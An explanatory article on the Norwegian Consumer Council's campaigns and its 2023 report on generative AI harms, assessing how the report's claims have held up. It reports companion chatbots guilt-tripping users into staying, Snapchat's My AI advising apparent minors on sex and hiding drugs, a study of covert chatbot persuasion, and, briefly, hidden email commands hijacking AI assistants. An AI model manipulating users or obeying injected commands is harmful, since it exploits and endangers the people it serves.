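# The Norwegian Consumer Council's "Ghost in the Machine" report on generative AI

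## The Norwegian Consumer Council and its earlier technology campaigns

The Norwegian Consumer Council's report *Ghost in the machine*, published in June 2023, covers the harms that generative AI may do to consumers, the laws that already apply to those harms and the steps the Council wants governments to take. Generative AI systems learn from large data sets to produce text, images, sound or video.

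The Norwegian Consumer Council (Forbrukerrådet), which published "Ghost in the Machine", is a campaigning organisation within the Norwegian state. Norway set it up in 1953 because buyers had much less power than sellers. Its latest annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026), describes it as an administrative body with special powers under the Ministry of Children and Families. In 2025 it received NOK 129.0 million (nearly USD 13 million) from the state budget and had 109 employees, many of them part-time. Mette Fossum became director at the start of 2026.

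The Consumer Council is independent in what it argues. Its statutes instruct it to push for consumers' interests, and the minister does not answer to parliament for what it says. It is much less independent in how it is run and funded, because the ministry appoints its board and writes its statutes, and its money is public.

The Consumer Council cannot fine a company or ban a product. Until 2021 it helped to settle individual disputes, but that year the state moved this work, along with the Council's last four regional offices, to a regulator. The Council kept its price-comparison service, advice line and advocacy. The advice line took 51,393 enquiries in 2025, and used cars and tradesmen were, as usual, the most common subjects. The technology campaigns for which the Council is known abroad are a small part of its work.

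### Two regulators with similar names

Forbrukertilsynet, the Norwegian Consumer Authority, is the regulator that took over the disputes. It enforces the Marketing Control Act and other consumer laws. According to its *About The Consumer Authority*, its main powers are to prohibit unlawful conduct and impose fines, and companies may appeal to a tribunal called the Market Council.

An electricity case from 2026 shows how the two bodies divide their work. The Consumer Council had complained that some suppliers sold variable-price contracts and then froze the price at a high level. Tu.no's *Forbrukertilsynet mener strømleverandører kan ha brutt loven* (2026) reports that Forbrukertilsynet wrote to every supplier in the country that freezing the price could be unlawful, and warned of fines. The Consumer Council then demanded that the suppliers pay customers back. Norwegian regulators cannot order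 such repayments, and the Council wants parliament to change that.

Complaints about personal data go to Datatilsynet, the data protection authority. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied in Norway since July 2018. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, for every use of personal data. It may not use "special categories" of data, such as health and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception also applies. According to *Datatilsynets og Personvernnemndas årsrapportar for 2025* (2026), from the digital policy ministry, Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, the government may not instruct Datatilsynet in individual cases. Appeals go to the Privacy Appeals Board, Personvernnemnda, which is also independent, and then to the courts.

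The same document suggests that complainants may face long waits, which is a problem for a campaigner that relies mainly on complaints. Datatilsynet had 65 employees at the end of 2025 and registered 5,532 new cases that year, up from 3,118 in 2019. It issued two fines in 2025 and told the ministry that it avoids sanctions where it can because they take so much casework. The actual waiting time at the Privacy Appeals Board had reached about 16 months.

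### How a campaign runs

Finn Lützow-Holm Myrstad, the Consumer Council's director of digital policy, has publicly represented it in most of its technology campaigns. He also sat on the Norwegian Privacy Commission, an expert group that the government appointed in 2020 and that reported in 2022.

The Consumer Council starts with a widely used product. Its staff go through the product screen by screen, or it pays a security firm to record what the product sends over the internet and to whom. It then publishes the results in Norwegian and English, with screenshots and a catchy title, and its lawyers turn the findings into complaints. The same facts can support two complaints. For example, a misleading consent screen may break the GDPR, which is a matter for Datatilsynet, and also count as unfair marketing, which is a matter for Forbrukertilsynet.

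Allied groups file at the same time. In Europe they mostly come through BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation, a Brussels federation of national consumer groups that the Consumer Council has belonged to since 1994. North American groups come through the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition of European and North American consumer groups. A multinational company can ignore a letter from Oslo more easily than the same letter sent in a dozen capitals and in Washington. Finally, the Consumer Council takes the case to lawmakers as evidence that existing rules are too weak or that nobody enforces them. It used the same network for the letters sent with the 2023 report.

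The early campaigns were cheap and rather theatrical. For "Appfail" in 2016, the Consumer Council had people read aloud the terms and conditions of 33 apps, which took almost 32 hours. It also complained to Datatilsynet that the running app Runkeeper passed on users' locations when the app was not in use. The company blamed a bug in its Android version and removed it without a ruling requiring it to do so.

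In December 2016, the Consumer Council turned to connected toys and showed that a stranger within Bluetooth range could talk and listen to a child through the doll My Friend Cayla. The doll's British distributor answered that such hacks were isolated and carried out by specialists. A year later, the French data protection authority gave the manufacturer formal notice after an alert from a French consumer group, but Germany's better-known ban on the doll followed a legal opinion by a law student, Stefan Hessel.

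In 2017 the security firm Mnemonic tested children's smartwatches for the Consumer Council and found that outsiders could take over some of them and track the wearer. The British seller of one model, the Gator, replied that it had moved its data to a new encrypted server. Acting on the Consumer Council's complaint, Datatilsynet ordered suppliers to stop processing personal data through the watches.

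### "Deceived by Design"

In June 2018, the Consumer Council published "Deceived by Design", a report on designs that work as their makers intend, unlike the security flaws in toys, which manufacturers presumably don't want. The report brought the term "dark pattern" into European consumer policy. The designer Harry Brignull had coined the term in 2010 for interface designs that steer people into choices against their own interest.

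In the spring of 2018, Facebook and Google responded to the GDPR by showing users pop-ups that asked them to review their privacy settings, and Microsoft did something similar in an update to Windows 10. Consumer Council staff clicked through all three and looked at which option the company had preselected, how many steps each choice took, how the text framed the choices, what users stood to lose by refusing, and whether they could put off the decision.

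Facebook and Google did worst. Both defaulted to the options that shared the most data, and users who wanted something else had to take more steps and use less prominent buttons. Facebook described face recognition as protection against impersonation and said little about its other uses. It also showed red dots behind the pop-up, as if new messages were waiting. Both companies told users that they could lose functions or their account if they refused. Microsoft did better because Windows 10 made users actively choose between options of similar weight, though the Consumer Council found some of its wording slanted too.

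Google replied that it had developed its controls over many years with extensive user testing. Facebook said it had spent 18 months preparing for the GDPR and had made its settings easier to find, and Microsoft said it was committed to complying with the law. None of this really answers the criticism, which was about how the choice was presented, not whether it existed.

A weakness of the study is that the Consumer Council examined only screens, so it could show which choice a design encouraged but not how many users it swayed. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, measured something close to this in an experiment with cookie banners. Removing the refuse button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. This large effect supports the Consumer Council's interpretation, though the experiment tested a different kind of screen.

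The Consumer Council and its allies asked European data protection authorities and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, to investigate. No regulator tied a fine to this request. The French authority fined Google EUR 50 million in January 2019, partly over a preselected setting for personalised advertising, but it acted on complaints that two other groups, noyb and La Quadrature du Net, had lodged before "Deceived by Design" came out. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 bans dark patterns on online platforms. The Consumer Council and many others had campaigned for such a rule, and how much the Council contributed to it is unknown.

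"Every Step You Take", a sequel published in November 2018, accused Google of using similar tricks to get people to switch on location tracking. Google replied that the main setting was off by default and that users could pause it or delete the data at any time. Seven consumer groups complained. The Irish data protection authority, which supervises Google in Europe, cited complaints from consumer organisations when it opened an inquiry in February 2020, but it had reached no final decision by June 2023. Google's USD 391.5 million settlement with 40 US states in 2022 resulted from an Associated Press investigation, not the Norwegian complaint.

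### "Out of Control" and the Grindr fine

For the next big campaign, "Out of Control", published in January 2020, Mnemonic installed ten popular Android apps and recorded the traffic that left the phone. The apps included Grindr, Tinder and OkCupid, two period-tracking apps and a children's game. Together the ten sent data to at least 135 companies involved in advertising or profiling. The Consumer Council argued that users could not give informed consent to this because they could not find out where their data went.

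The Council chose Grindr, a dating app mainly for gay, bisexual and transgender people, as its legal test case. It joined noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, in filing complaints with Datatilsynet against the app and five advertising firms that received its data. Grindr rejected several of the report's conclusions but said it welcomed the discussion. Twitter owned one of the five firms, the ad exchange MoPub, and suspended Grindr's MoPub account while it investigated.

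Grindr had no office in Europe, so Datatilsynet could decide the case itself. Under the GDPR, most complaints about a multinational go to the authority in the country of its European headquarters, which is why the Google case went to Dublin.

In January 2021 Datatilsynet announced a fine of NOK 100 million against Grindr. That December it reduced the fine to NOK 65 million because of new information about the company's finances and changes Grindr had made to its consent screen. The Nomad Today reported at the time that even the reduced fine was the largest in the regulator's history. Grindr appealed. The Consumer Council, whose complaint had led to the fine, stayed involved in the case. In March 2022 it replied to the appeal through the law firm Hjort, after Datatilsynet extended the deadline to allow it to do so (Forbrukerrådet, 2022).

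Grindr lost every challenge to the fine. The Privacy Appeals Board upheld it in September 2023, and the Oslo District Court did the same on 1 July 2024 (Oslo tingrett, 2024). The Borgarting Court of Appeal dismissed the company's last appeal on 21 October 2025. The August 2026 report from the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) lists no later ruling.

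The appeal judgment covers 20 July 2018 to 7 April 2020 and is far more detailed than the original complaint could be. PPC Land's *Grindr pays £26m to settle UK claim over alleged HIV data sharing* (2026), an article in the advertising trade press, sets out the main findings. Grindr passed on users' advertising identifiers, IP addresses, GPS positions, and self-reported age and gender, along with the App ID, a code that shows which app the data comes from. Grindr had between seven and ten advertising partners at the time, but one of them, MoPub, had 160 partners of its own, and one of those reserved the right to share the data with 4,000 more.

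Two of the court's conclusions apply beyond Grindr. The court held that the App ID alone was information about sexual orientation, because it showed that someone used the app. It rejected Grindr's argument that, because the app is open to anyone, using it does not reveal a person's orientation. By the court's reasoning, an app for people with a particular illness or faith would have the same problem, even if it never sent explicit information about either. The court also held that users had not consented, since they could only accept the whole privacy policy or do without the app. It found the company's statement that it did not sell personal information for advertising "clearly misleading", according to the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Grindr loses appeal* (2025).

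The fine may not have hurt Grindr much. Grindr's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its accounts from March 2026, records that the company paid the NOK 65 million on 11 February 2026, a little over six years after the complaint, and still disputes NOK 16.8 million in interest. The note also shows that in October 2023 Grindr received about the same amount as the fine from an escrow account it had set up with its former Chinese owner, Kunlun. This covered most of the fine for its present shareholders. The fine was about an eighth of Grindr's 2024 advertising revenue, which PPC Land puts at USD 53.7 million.

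Myrstad said after the judgment that he expected the whole digital advertising industry to change its practices. One fine is weak support for that hope. The case covered the free version of the app and a consent screen that Grindr had replaced in April 2020. It did not cover the conduct of the five advertising firms, which Datatilsynet handled separately.

In September 2026 Grindr also agreed to pay GBP 26 million, more than five times the Norwegian fine, to about 12,000 British users over its data practices before 2020. It admitted no liability and said it had since overhauled its privacy programme. A London law firm brought the claim, partly over the sharing of users' HIV status, which other Norwegian researchers had exposed in 2018.

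### Leaving Amazon Prime

In January 2021 the Consumer Council again examined on-screen design, this time the steps for cancelling Amazon Prime, the retailer's paid membership. Staff recorded the whole process, which led through several pages that reminded members of what they would lose, offered other plans and placed buttons for keeping the membership beside the one for ending it. Signing up took very little effort by comparison. The Consumer Council complained to Forbrukertilsynet that the cancellation process was an unfair commercial practice. Other European groups approached their own authorities, and Public Citizen and other US groups wrote to the FTC. Amazon answered that the process was clear and that members could cancel at any time with a few clicks or a phone call.

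On 1 July 2022 the European Commission announced that Amazon would let members in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, which includes Norway, cancel with two clicks through a prominent button. The Commission wrote that its talks with Amazon had followed a complaint from BEUC, the Consumer Council and TACD. Amazon paid no fine, but within 18 months of the report it made cancelling easier for tens of millions of people. The Grindr case took four times as long to produce a payment.

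The American result is far bigger but much harder to credit to the Norwegian Consumer Council. The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023, alleging that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their clear consent and then made it hard to cancel, with a process of four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. In September 2025, days into the trial, Amazon agreed to pay USD 2.5 billion, made up of a 1 billion civil penalty and 1.5 billion in customer refunds. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had always followed the law.

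Forbrukerrådet calls this settlement a "direct consequence" of its 2021 report and the coordinated complaint, and counts the whole sum as a record fine. The report may well have helped to start the FTC's investigation, which opened in March 2021, two months after the American groups had written. But the public record does not establish that the settlement was a direct consequence. The FTC did not credit the complaint when it announced the settlement. Much of its case concerned enrolment, which the Consumer Council had not examined, and the agency relied heavily on internal Amazon documents that no consumer group could have obtained.

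### From complaints to bans

By then the Consumer Council had begun to call for bans on whole practices. In June 2021 it joined a coalition of more than 50 organisations in calling for an end to surveillance-based advertising, which targets people using data about their behaviour. IAB Europe, the industry's trade body, objected that such advertising pays for free content and helps small firms find customers. The EU adopted a partial ban in the Digital Services Act, which forbids platforms from targeting advertising at minors through profiling, or at anyone on the basis of special-category data. The Consumer Council's annual report for 2025 still listed a full ban as a goal.

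"Insert Coin", published in May 2022, criticized loot boxes, packages that video game players buy without knowing what is inside. The Consumer Council estimated that a player of the football game FIFA 22 might have to spend around EUR 13,500 to get one particular star. Electronic Arts, the game's publisher, said such purchases were optional and that most players never made them. Twenty consumer groups in 18 countries backed the call for regulation, and the European Parliament asked for stronger rules in January 2023. There was still no EU-wide ban on loot boxes when the Consumer Council turned to generative AI.

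## The harms the report describes, and how its claims have held up

Staff at the Norwegian Consumer Council wrote "Ghost in the Machine" between February and May 2023, just after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing digital service up to that time. They collected what researchers, regulators and journalists had already published and, unlike in the earlier campaigns, ran no tests of their own. BEUC, the German consumer federation vzbv, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, the digital rights group Access Now and academics in Bergen contributed. The staff used no papers published after 1 June and called the report a snapshot.

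This was a sensible way to cover a fast-moving subject, but it made the report depend heavily on its sources. Several of its most striking figures come from news stories about studies rather than the studies themselves, and at least one figure appears without an important qualification from the original study.

### Who is responsible for a chatbot

A generative AI product usually involves several parties, and the Consumer Council identified five roles. A data set assembler collects text or images. A developer trains a baseline model on them, and a downstream developer may adapt that model to a narrower purpose. A deployer offers it to the public in a product or service, and an end user writes the prompts. One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

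The image generator Stable Diffusion shows why this blurs responsibility. LAION, a German non-profit, assembled a huge list of links to pictures on the web, some of which led to confidential medical information. Stability AI trained the model and released it for anyone to download. Private individuals can train their own versions on anyone's face, and Stability AI has no way to stop them. A woman who finds her face in a pornographic fake could reasonably complain about all three, and each could blame the other two.

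Closed models, which run on the owner's servers, create a different problem. The payments company Klarna planned to build ChatGPT into its shopping service. If the chatbot recommends a bad product, Klarna can't explain why unless OpenAI tells it how the model works. OpenAI had refused to publish these details, citing competition and safety. The customer may not even know which company to contact.

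The Consumer Council also feared that a few companies would control the technology, since few others could afford to train a baseline model. Google and Microsoft could push their chatbots through search engines and office software that millions of people already used. At the time, Bing's chatbot worked only in Microsoft's own browser. A chatbot that gives one answer instead of a page of links makes it easier for a platform to favour its own products, and it takes visitors away from the publishers whose articles it draws on.

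Open models weaken this control, but anyone can remove their content filters, which makes the filters almost useless. The Consumer Council described both effects but never really settled which worried it more.

### Models built from existing material

Much of the report rests on the Consumer Council's description of generative AI models as "fundamentally designed to reproduce existing material", although perhaps in novel ways. The report also borrows the phrase "stochastic parrot" from Emily Bender and colleagues, who used it for a system that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

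Bias follows fairly directly from this. Image generators tended to show manual labourers when asked for "African workers" and people in white-collar jobs when asked for "European workers". They also sexualised women, especially women of colour, far more than men. Companies mostly responded by filtering the output, which the Consumer Council compared to a game of whack-a-mole. Filters also block harmless material. The image generator Midjourney, for example, banned anatomical terms to keep out pornography. The Consumer Council wanted developers to clean up the training data instead.

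The same training data raises privacy and copyright questions. People who post a photo on social media don't expect a company to train a model on it. Three artists sued Stability AI and Midjourney in January 2023 for using copyrighted pictures. Stability AI let artists opt out, but this required action from people who had never asked to take part.

Models also make things up. ChatGPT produced false stories that a professor was involved in a sexual harassment scandal and that a mayor had served time in prison. The news site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors. Portugal's government announced a version of ChatGPT that would give citizens legal advice. The Consumer Council made the good point that users of better models are less likely to notice a mistake in the hundredth answer if the first 99 were right.

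However, the "existing material" description no longer describes well what the models can do. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Claude could not have reproduced an earlier proof, because none existed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

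Alpöge did much of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But a model that only parrots its training data would be unlikely to make such a suggestion on a problem that had gone unsolved for 167 years.

The best defence of the Consumer Council is that its warnings about harm don't depend on the strong version of the claim. A model can help prove a new theorem and still draw African workers as labourers, since it can learn both mathematics and stereotypes from the same human material. Someone whose photo a company used without asking has the same complaint however original the model's output is.

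### Artificial general intelligence and existential risk

The low estimate of the models' abilities mattered more when the Consumer Council discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match humans across a broad range of intellectual tasks. The Council said it would not consider AGI further because such systems did not exist and might never exist, and because generative AI could not think or reason.

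Leaving AGI out was reasonable for a consumer organisation, because a chatbot can cheat people without having general intelligence. The reason the report gave is much weaker now. People still disagree about what would count as AGI, but the mathematical results of 2026 make it hard to argue that generative AI is wholly different from it.

The Consumer Council also argued that talk of AI wiping out humanity could itself do harm. In the spring of 2023, an open letter had called for a pause in AI development, and leading scientists and chief executives signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Consumer Council worried that such warnings drew attention away from current problems and might leave them "insufficiently regulated". It added that calling AI an existential threat implies that discrimination and privacy are marginal concerns. That doesn't follow,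 because a person can worry about both a future catastrophe and a biased credit decision today.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about existential risks, others read about immediate harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The existential-risk items made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group of the final experiment, people thought immediate harms were more likely than catastrophe.

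One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not reappear in the third and largest experiment.

Existential risk may not be a strong competitor for public attention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rose when the messages were about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. This supports the Consumer Council's choice of subject.

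Another version of the distraction argument holds that talk of doom increases hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT's success attracted the investment, and that the rush of development then made people more worried about extinction.

The Consumer Council could best reply that it was mainly worried about regulation, since a survey of the public can't show how lawmakers and regulators use their limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like AI, raises the same reservation about Hoes and Gilardi's results and treats the effect on funding and regulatory attention as an open question. The claim therefore looks wrong about ordinary people, though it hasn't been tested on governments and remains unproven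 there.

### Chatbots that act human

The Consumer Council was particularly critical of chatbots that imitate feelings. Its main example was Replika, an app that plays the part of a friend or romantic partner. Replika told users it loved them and appeared sad if they rarely opened the app. It also sold them extras, including "selfies" and a virtual marriage.

In February 2023 the Italian data protection authority found that Replika was collecting children's personal data without a legal basis. Replika's developer, Luka, then restricted the app so heavily that its companions reportedly stopped remembering past conversations. Some users were heartbroken, even though they had known they were talking to software. In 2025 the authority fined Luka EUR 5 million for the missing legal basis and its poor age checks.

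Snapchat's My AI reached a much younger audience. The company offered it first to paying subscribers and, within a few months, to everyone. The chatbot advised a researcher posing as a 13-year-old girl about having sex with a 31-year-old, and told a journalist posing as a minor how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana.

The Consumer Council concluded from cases like these that a model simulating human emotion is "inherently manipulative". That goes too far, because a customer service bot that apologises for a late parcel simulates an emotion but hardly manipulates anyone. The Consumer Council itself noted that developers can choose whether to include such traits.

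Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School found in 2025 that this choice matters when they studied how six companion apps, including Replika, replied to users who said goodbye. In roughly four cases out of ten, the app tried to keep the user there, for example by making them feel guilty, but one of the six apps never did this. The results support the Consumer Council's suspicion of the industry more than they support its use of the word "inherently".

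The Consumer Council had stronger support for its argument that telling people they are talking to a machine is not enough to protect them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion, because product design and company practice affect how much people trust a chatbot, whatever they know about it.

Evidence that chatbots can change minds is now much stronger than it was in 2023. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and almost three times as good as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

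However, the Consumer Council was most worried about hidden influence, which is different from open persuasion. Microsoft and Google had both announced advertising in their chatbots, and a friendly chatbot could coax out personal details that help target the ads. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla came closer to testing hidden influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026). Their chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

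This is reassuring about covert political persuasion, at least on the scale of that experiment, which had 3,160 participants. It is less reassuring about shopping, because most people probably care less about which coffee machine they buy than about economic policy, and may be easier to influence. The experiment also didn't involve an AI companion that its users loved.

### Fakes, fraud and the 90% estimate

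Deepfakes are realistic synthetic pictures, recordings or videos of real people. The Consumer Council cited an estimate by the company Sensity that 96% of deepfake images were sexually explicit pictures of women who had not consented. It also pointed out that deepfakes help people deny the truth, since a corrupt official can dismiss a genuine leak as AI-generated.

The report argues that watermarks, the hidden or visible marks that identify a picture as synthetic, are unreliable. A user can crop out a visible mark, or take a screenshot to remove information stored in the file. Text is even harder to mark, and OpenAI's own tool for detecting AI-written text was only 26% accurate. A false alarm can do serious damage, because a student has almost no way to prove that ChatGPT did not write an essay.

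Generative AI can make familiar kinds of fraud easier. Chatbots let a scammer hold many convincing conversations at once, and voice generators can imitate a victim's relatives. One reporter got past his own bank's voice check with a synthetic copy of his voice. Criminals can also hide commands in an email for an AI assistant to carry out when it reads the message.

To show the scale of the problem, the Consumer Council cited a 2022 Europol estimate that AI might be producing some 90% of online content by 2026. The estimate comes from *Facing reality?*, a paper on deepfakes that Europol's Innovation Lab published before ChatGPT was released. Europol was repeating a forecast that it attributed to experts, not reporting its own measurements.

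The forecast is also too vague to test properly. If "online content" means everything on the internet, AI would have had to produce nine times as much as people had ever posted there. The forecast more plausibly refers to a share of new material. In 2025, the marketing firm Graphite ran a detector over 65,000 English-language web articles and classed about half of the recent ones as AI-written, far below 90%. This result isn't conclusive, because detectors make mistakes and articles are only one kind of content.

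The Consumer Council could fairly answer that half would be bad enough. It argued that people lose trust when they can't tell what is real. That can happen well before synthetic material makes up most of the internet.

### The people behind the machine, and the people it replaces

In May 2023 an American charity for people with eating disorders laid off its helpline staff and offered a chatbot instead. The Consumer Council used the case to warn that automation can take human help away from people who badly need it. What happened next supported the warning. The charity took the chatbot offline within days of the news, after complaints that it was giving users dieting advice.

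The Consumer Council expected similar but less dangerous problems in ordinary customer service, a subject it returned to in a 2026 survey. A human agent might forgive a payment that is one day late, while an automated system applies the rule. Having an employee make the final decision doesn't necessarily help. Employees who accept the machine's answer can blame the machine if it is wrong, but those who overrule it slow everyone down and have to justify themselves.

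Generative AI also depends on workers its users never see. To make ChatGPT less toxic, OpenAI hired Sama, an American company that advertised its ethical approach, to label descriptions of sexual violence and other abuse so that a model could learn to recognise them. Sama's workers in Kenya earned under USD 2 an hour and spent nine hours a day on this material with little psychological support. *Time* magazine exposed the arrangement. The Consumer Council called such labour "ghost work" and wanted companies to name their contractors.

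### Energy and water

The Consumer Council said that AI was adding to climate change, although some companies present it as a way to fight the problem. It also said that nobody could tell how much AI was adding because developers published so little. It praised the start-up Hugging Face for disclosing the emissions of its language model BLOOM, even though training and preparing that model had produced as much carbon dioxide as 60 flights between New York and London.

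Some of the report's other evidence was alarmist. The report repeated a prediction from about 2018 that computing could need more electricity within a decade than the world generates. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites a later projection that AI will use 85 to 134 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2027. The world generates roughly 30,000 terawatt-hours a year. AI is only part of computing, but the old prediction is clearly not coming true.

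The report's clearest mistake concerns water, which data centres evaporate to cool their servers. The Consumer Council wrote that ChatGPT used half a litre "just for completing a basic exchange with an end user". It took the figure from a Gizmodo story, which described a basic exchange as "roughly 25-50 questions". The Consumer Council left out that detail, and most readers would take a basic exchange to mean one question and one answer.

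Shaolei Ren, one of the researchers behind the estimate, gave a similar range at the time. He told Syed (2023) in *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* that half a litre covered about 20 to 50 questions and answers, or 10 to 25 millilitres each. The current version of the study gives 10 to 50 medium-length responses for the same half litre, depending on when and where the model runs.

Companies have since published their own figures. These differ enormously, partly because some count only the water that cools the servers and others include the water power stations use to generate the electricity.

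| Source of the figure | Model | Water counted | Millilitres per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, US average | Cooling only | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-3, US average | Cooling and electricity | 16.9 |
| Google | Gemini, median text prompt | Cooling only | 0.26 |
| Mistral | Le Chat, 400-token query | Direct and indirect use | 45 |

Google's figure comes from *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), and Mistral's from *Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks that also points out what Google left out. Half a litre of water is enough for about 1,900 prompts by Google's count and 11 by Mistral's, so both figures are far below half a litre per question.

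The Consumer Council has a stronger case on total water use. *How Hungry is AI?* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4o would evaporate at least 1.3 million cubic metres of water in 2025, about as much as 1.2 million people drink in a year. The Consumer Council's figure for training GPT-3 was, if anything, too low. It used an estimate of 700,000 litres for cooling, while Li and colleagues put the total at 5.4 million litres, including the water used to generate electricity.

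The report's demand for disclosure has held up best. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of data centre operators measure how efficiently they use water. The gap between Google's and Mistral's figures also shows that a figure means little until the company explains what it counted.

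## What the report asked of governments, and what they did

The Consumer Council argued that regulators could act against most of these harms without a new law. The ordinary rules on privacy, fair selling and safety apply to chatbots and image generators because companies offer them to consumers. At the launch, Myrstad said that many of the challenges "can be tackled using the laws we already have" (Norwegian Consumer Council, *New report*, 2023).

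The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. The Norwegian Consumer Council expected the Act to apply in full in the spring of 2026 at the earliest. The Council wanted regulators to start investigating at once, partly because no court had yet ruled on how existing laws applied to generative AI.

### The laws that already applied

The GDPR has the broadest scope, covering personal data in the training set, users' prompts and the output, even when the output is false. It may also cover the model itself, since researchers have extracted training data from language models.

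OpenAI was the Consumer Council's main example. The company had almost certainly trained ChatGPT on Europeans' personal data, and it set out a legal basis for this only after the Italian data protection authority intervened. OpenAI then let people opt out, but few people know when a company has trained a model on their data. OpenAI also warned that it might be unable to correct false statements about someone, although the GDPR gives people a right to correction. The Consumer Council doubted that general-purpose models, in their current form, could comply with the GDPR.

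The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading or aggressive practices that lead an average consumer to make a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have made. A shopping chatbot that gives false information about a product is a fairly simple case. A chatbot that pretends to be in love to keep the user chatting is harder, because the user may never buy anything. The European Commission's 2021 guidelines treat continuing to scroll as a transactional decision, but they don't bind the courts.

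The product safety directive in force in June 2023 did not clearly cover software or mental health. The regulation that replaced it in December 2024 covers both, which makes it easier to act against, for example, a chatbot that gives harmful advice to someone with a mental illness. Safety authorities may also step in as a precaution, before there is scientific proof of harm.

Competition law allows a company to be dominant but forbids it to abuse that position. A company with a dominant AI shopping assistant, for example, might break the law by hiding its rivals' products. The Consumer Council wanted competition authorities to watch the market before any company became dominant, as the British authority had started to do.

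The biggest gap was compensation. The EU's Product Liability Directive dates from 1985, and lawyers disagreed about whether it covered software. The EU's Court of Justice had also ruled in 2021 that wrong information is not a defective product, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The Consumer Council concluded that, because chatbots produce information, the directive most likely did not help their users.

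The European Commission had proposed two liability laws, and the Consumer Council found both too weak. The revised Product Liability Directive would cover software but exclude non-material harm, which in the Consumer Council's view makes up most of the harm from generative AI. Under the AI Liability Directive, consumers would have to prove that a company had broken the rules, which takes technical and legal knowledge that few people have. The Consumer Council wanted the burden of proof to fall on the company.

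### Rights for consumers and duties for companies

The report sets out eight principles. Generative AI must not weaken existing consumer and human rights. People should be able to object to an important decision made with AI and get an explanation, have their data deleted from a model, and reach a human at no extra cost. They should also have a right to compensation and collective legal action, and a right to complain to a regulator or go to court. The eighth principle requires companies to make all of this work in practice.

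Many of these rights already existed in some form. The detailed proposals went much further:

- Lawmakers should ban some manipulative techniques. This could include strict limits on chatbots that use the first person and emojis or simulate emotions, depending on the context, with tighter rules for children.
- Some uses, such as those that could exploit children, might need a regulator's approval before launch.
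- Regulators should be able to recall a product, or order a company to delete all or part of an AI system.
- Independent researchers and regulators should be able to audit models, training data and content moderation.
- Companies should publish the energy use, water use and carbon emissions of a model over its whole life, and commit to reducing them by a set date.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already used deletion as a remedy. In 2021, for example, it required the photo app Everalbum to delete face recognition algorithms built from users' pictures. The proposed limits on first-person language were more novel and vaguer, since the Consumer Council did not say which chatbots should stop using the word "I".

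### The letters

BEUC had been asking for investigations since 30 March 2023, when it published *Investigation by EU authorities needed into ChatGPT technology* (2023). On the same day, an American group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, complained to the FTC about OpenAI's GPT-4.

BEUC then sent two letters in April. The first, on 12 April, went to the network of national product safety authorities and was mainly about mental health. The second, *Call for action to open an inquiry on generative AI systems* (2023), warned the network of consumer protection authorities about false information and misleading advertising. In a passage that RTÉ quoted, BEUC asked them to investigate the risks "as a matter of urgency".

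On 20 June 2023, the day the report came out, national consumer groups wrote to their authorities, and TACD wrote to President Joe Biden. Sources put the number of participants at 13 to 15, depending on whether they count countries or organisations and whether they include supporters such as TACD. BEUC's *Consumer groups call on regulators to investigate generative AI risks* (2023) names 14 groups in 13 countries, plus a French group that published a warning to consumers.

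The Danish group Forbrugerrådet Tænk sent its letter, *Opfordring til at undersøge konsekvenserne af generativ kunstig intelligens* (2023), to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, with copies to the data protection authority, the business ministry and the consumer ombudsman. It asked the authorities to begin an investigation as soon as possible and to coordinate closely. It said that the AI Act would probably not take full effect for three or four years. It had also asked the data protection authority to check whether Snapchat's My AI complied with the GDPR.

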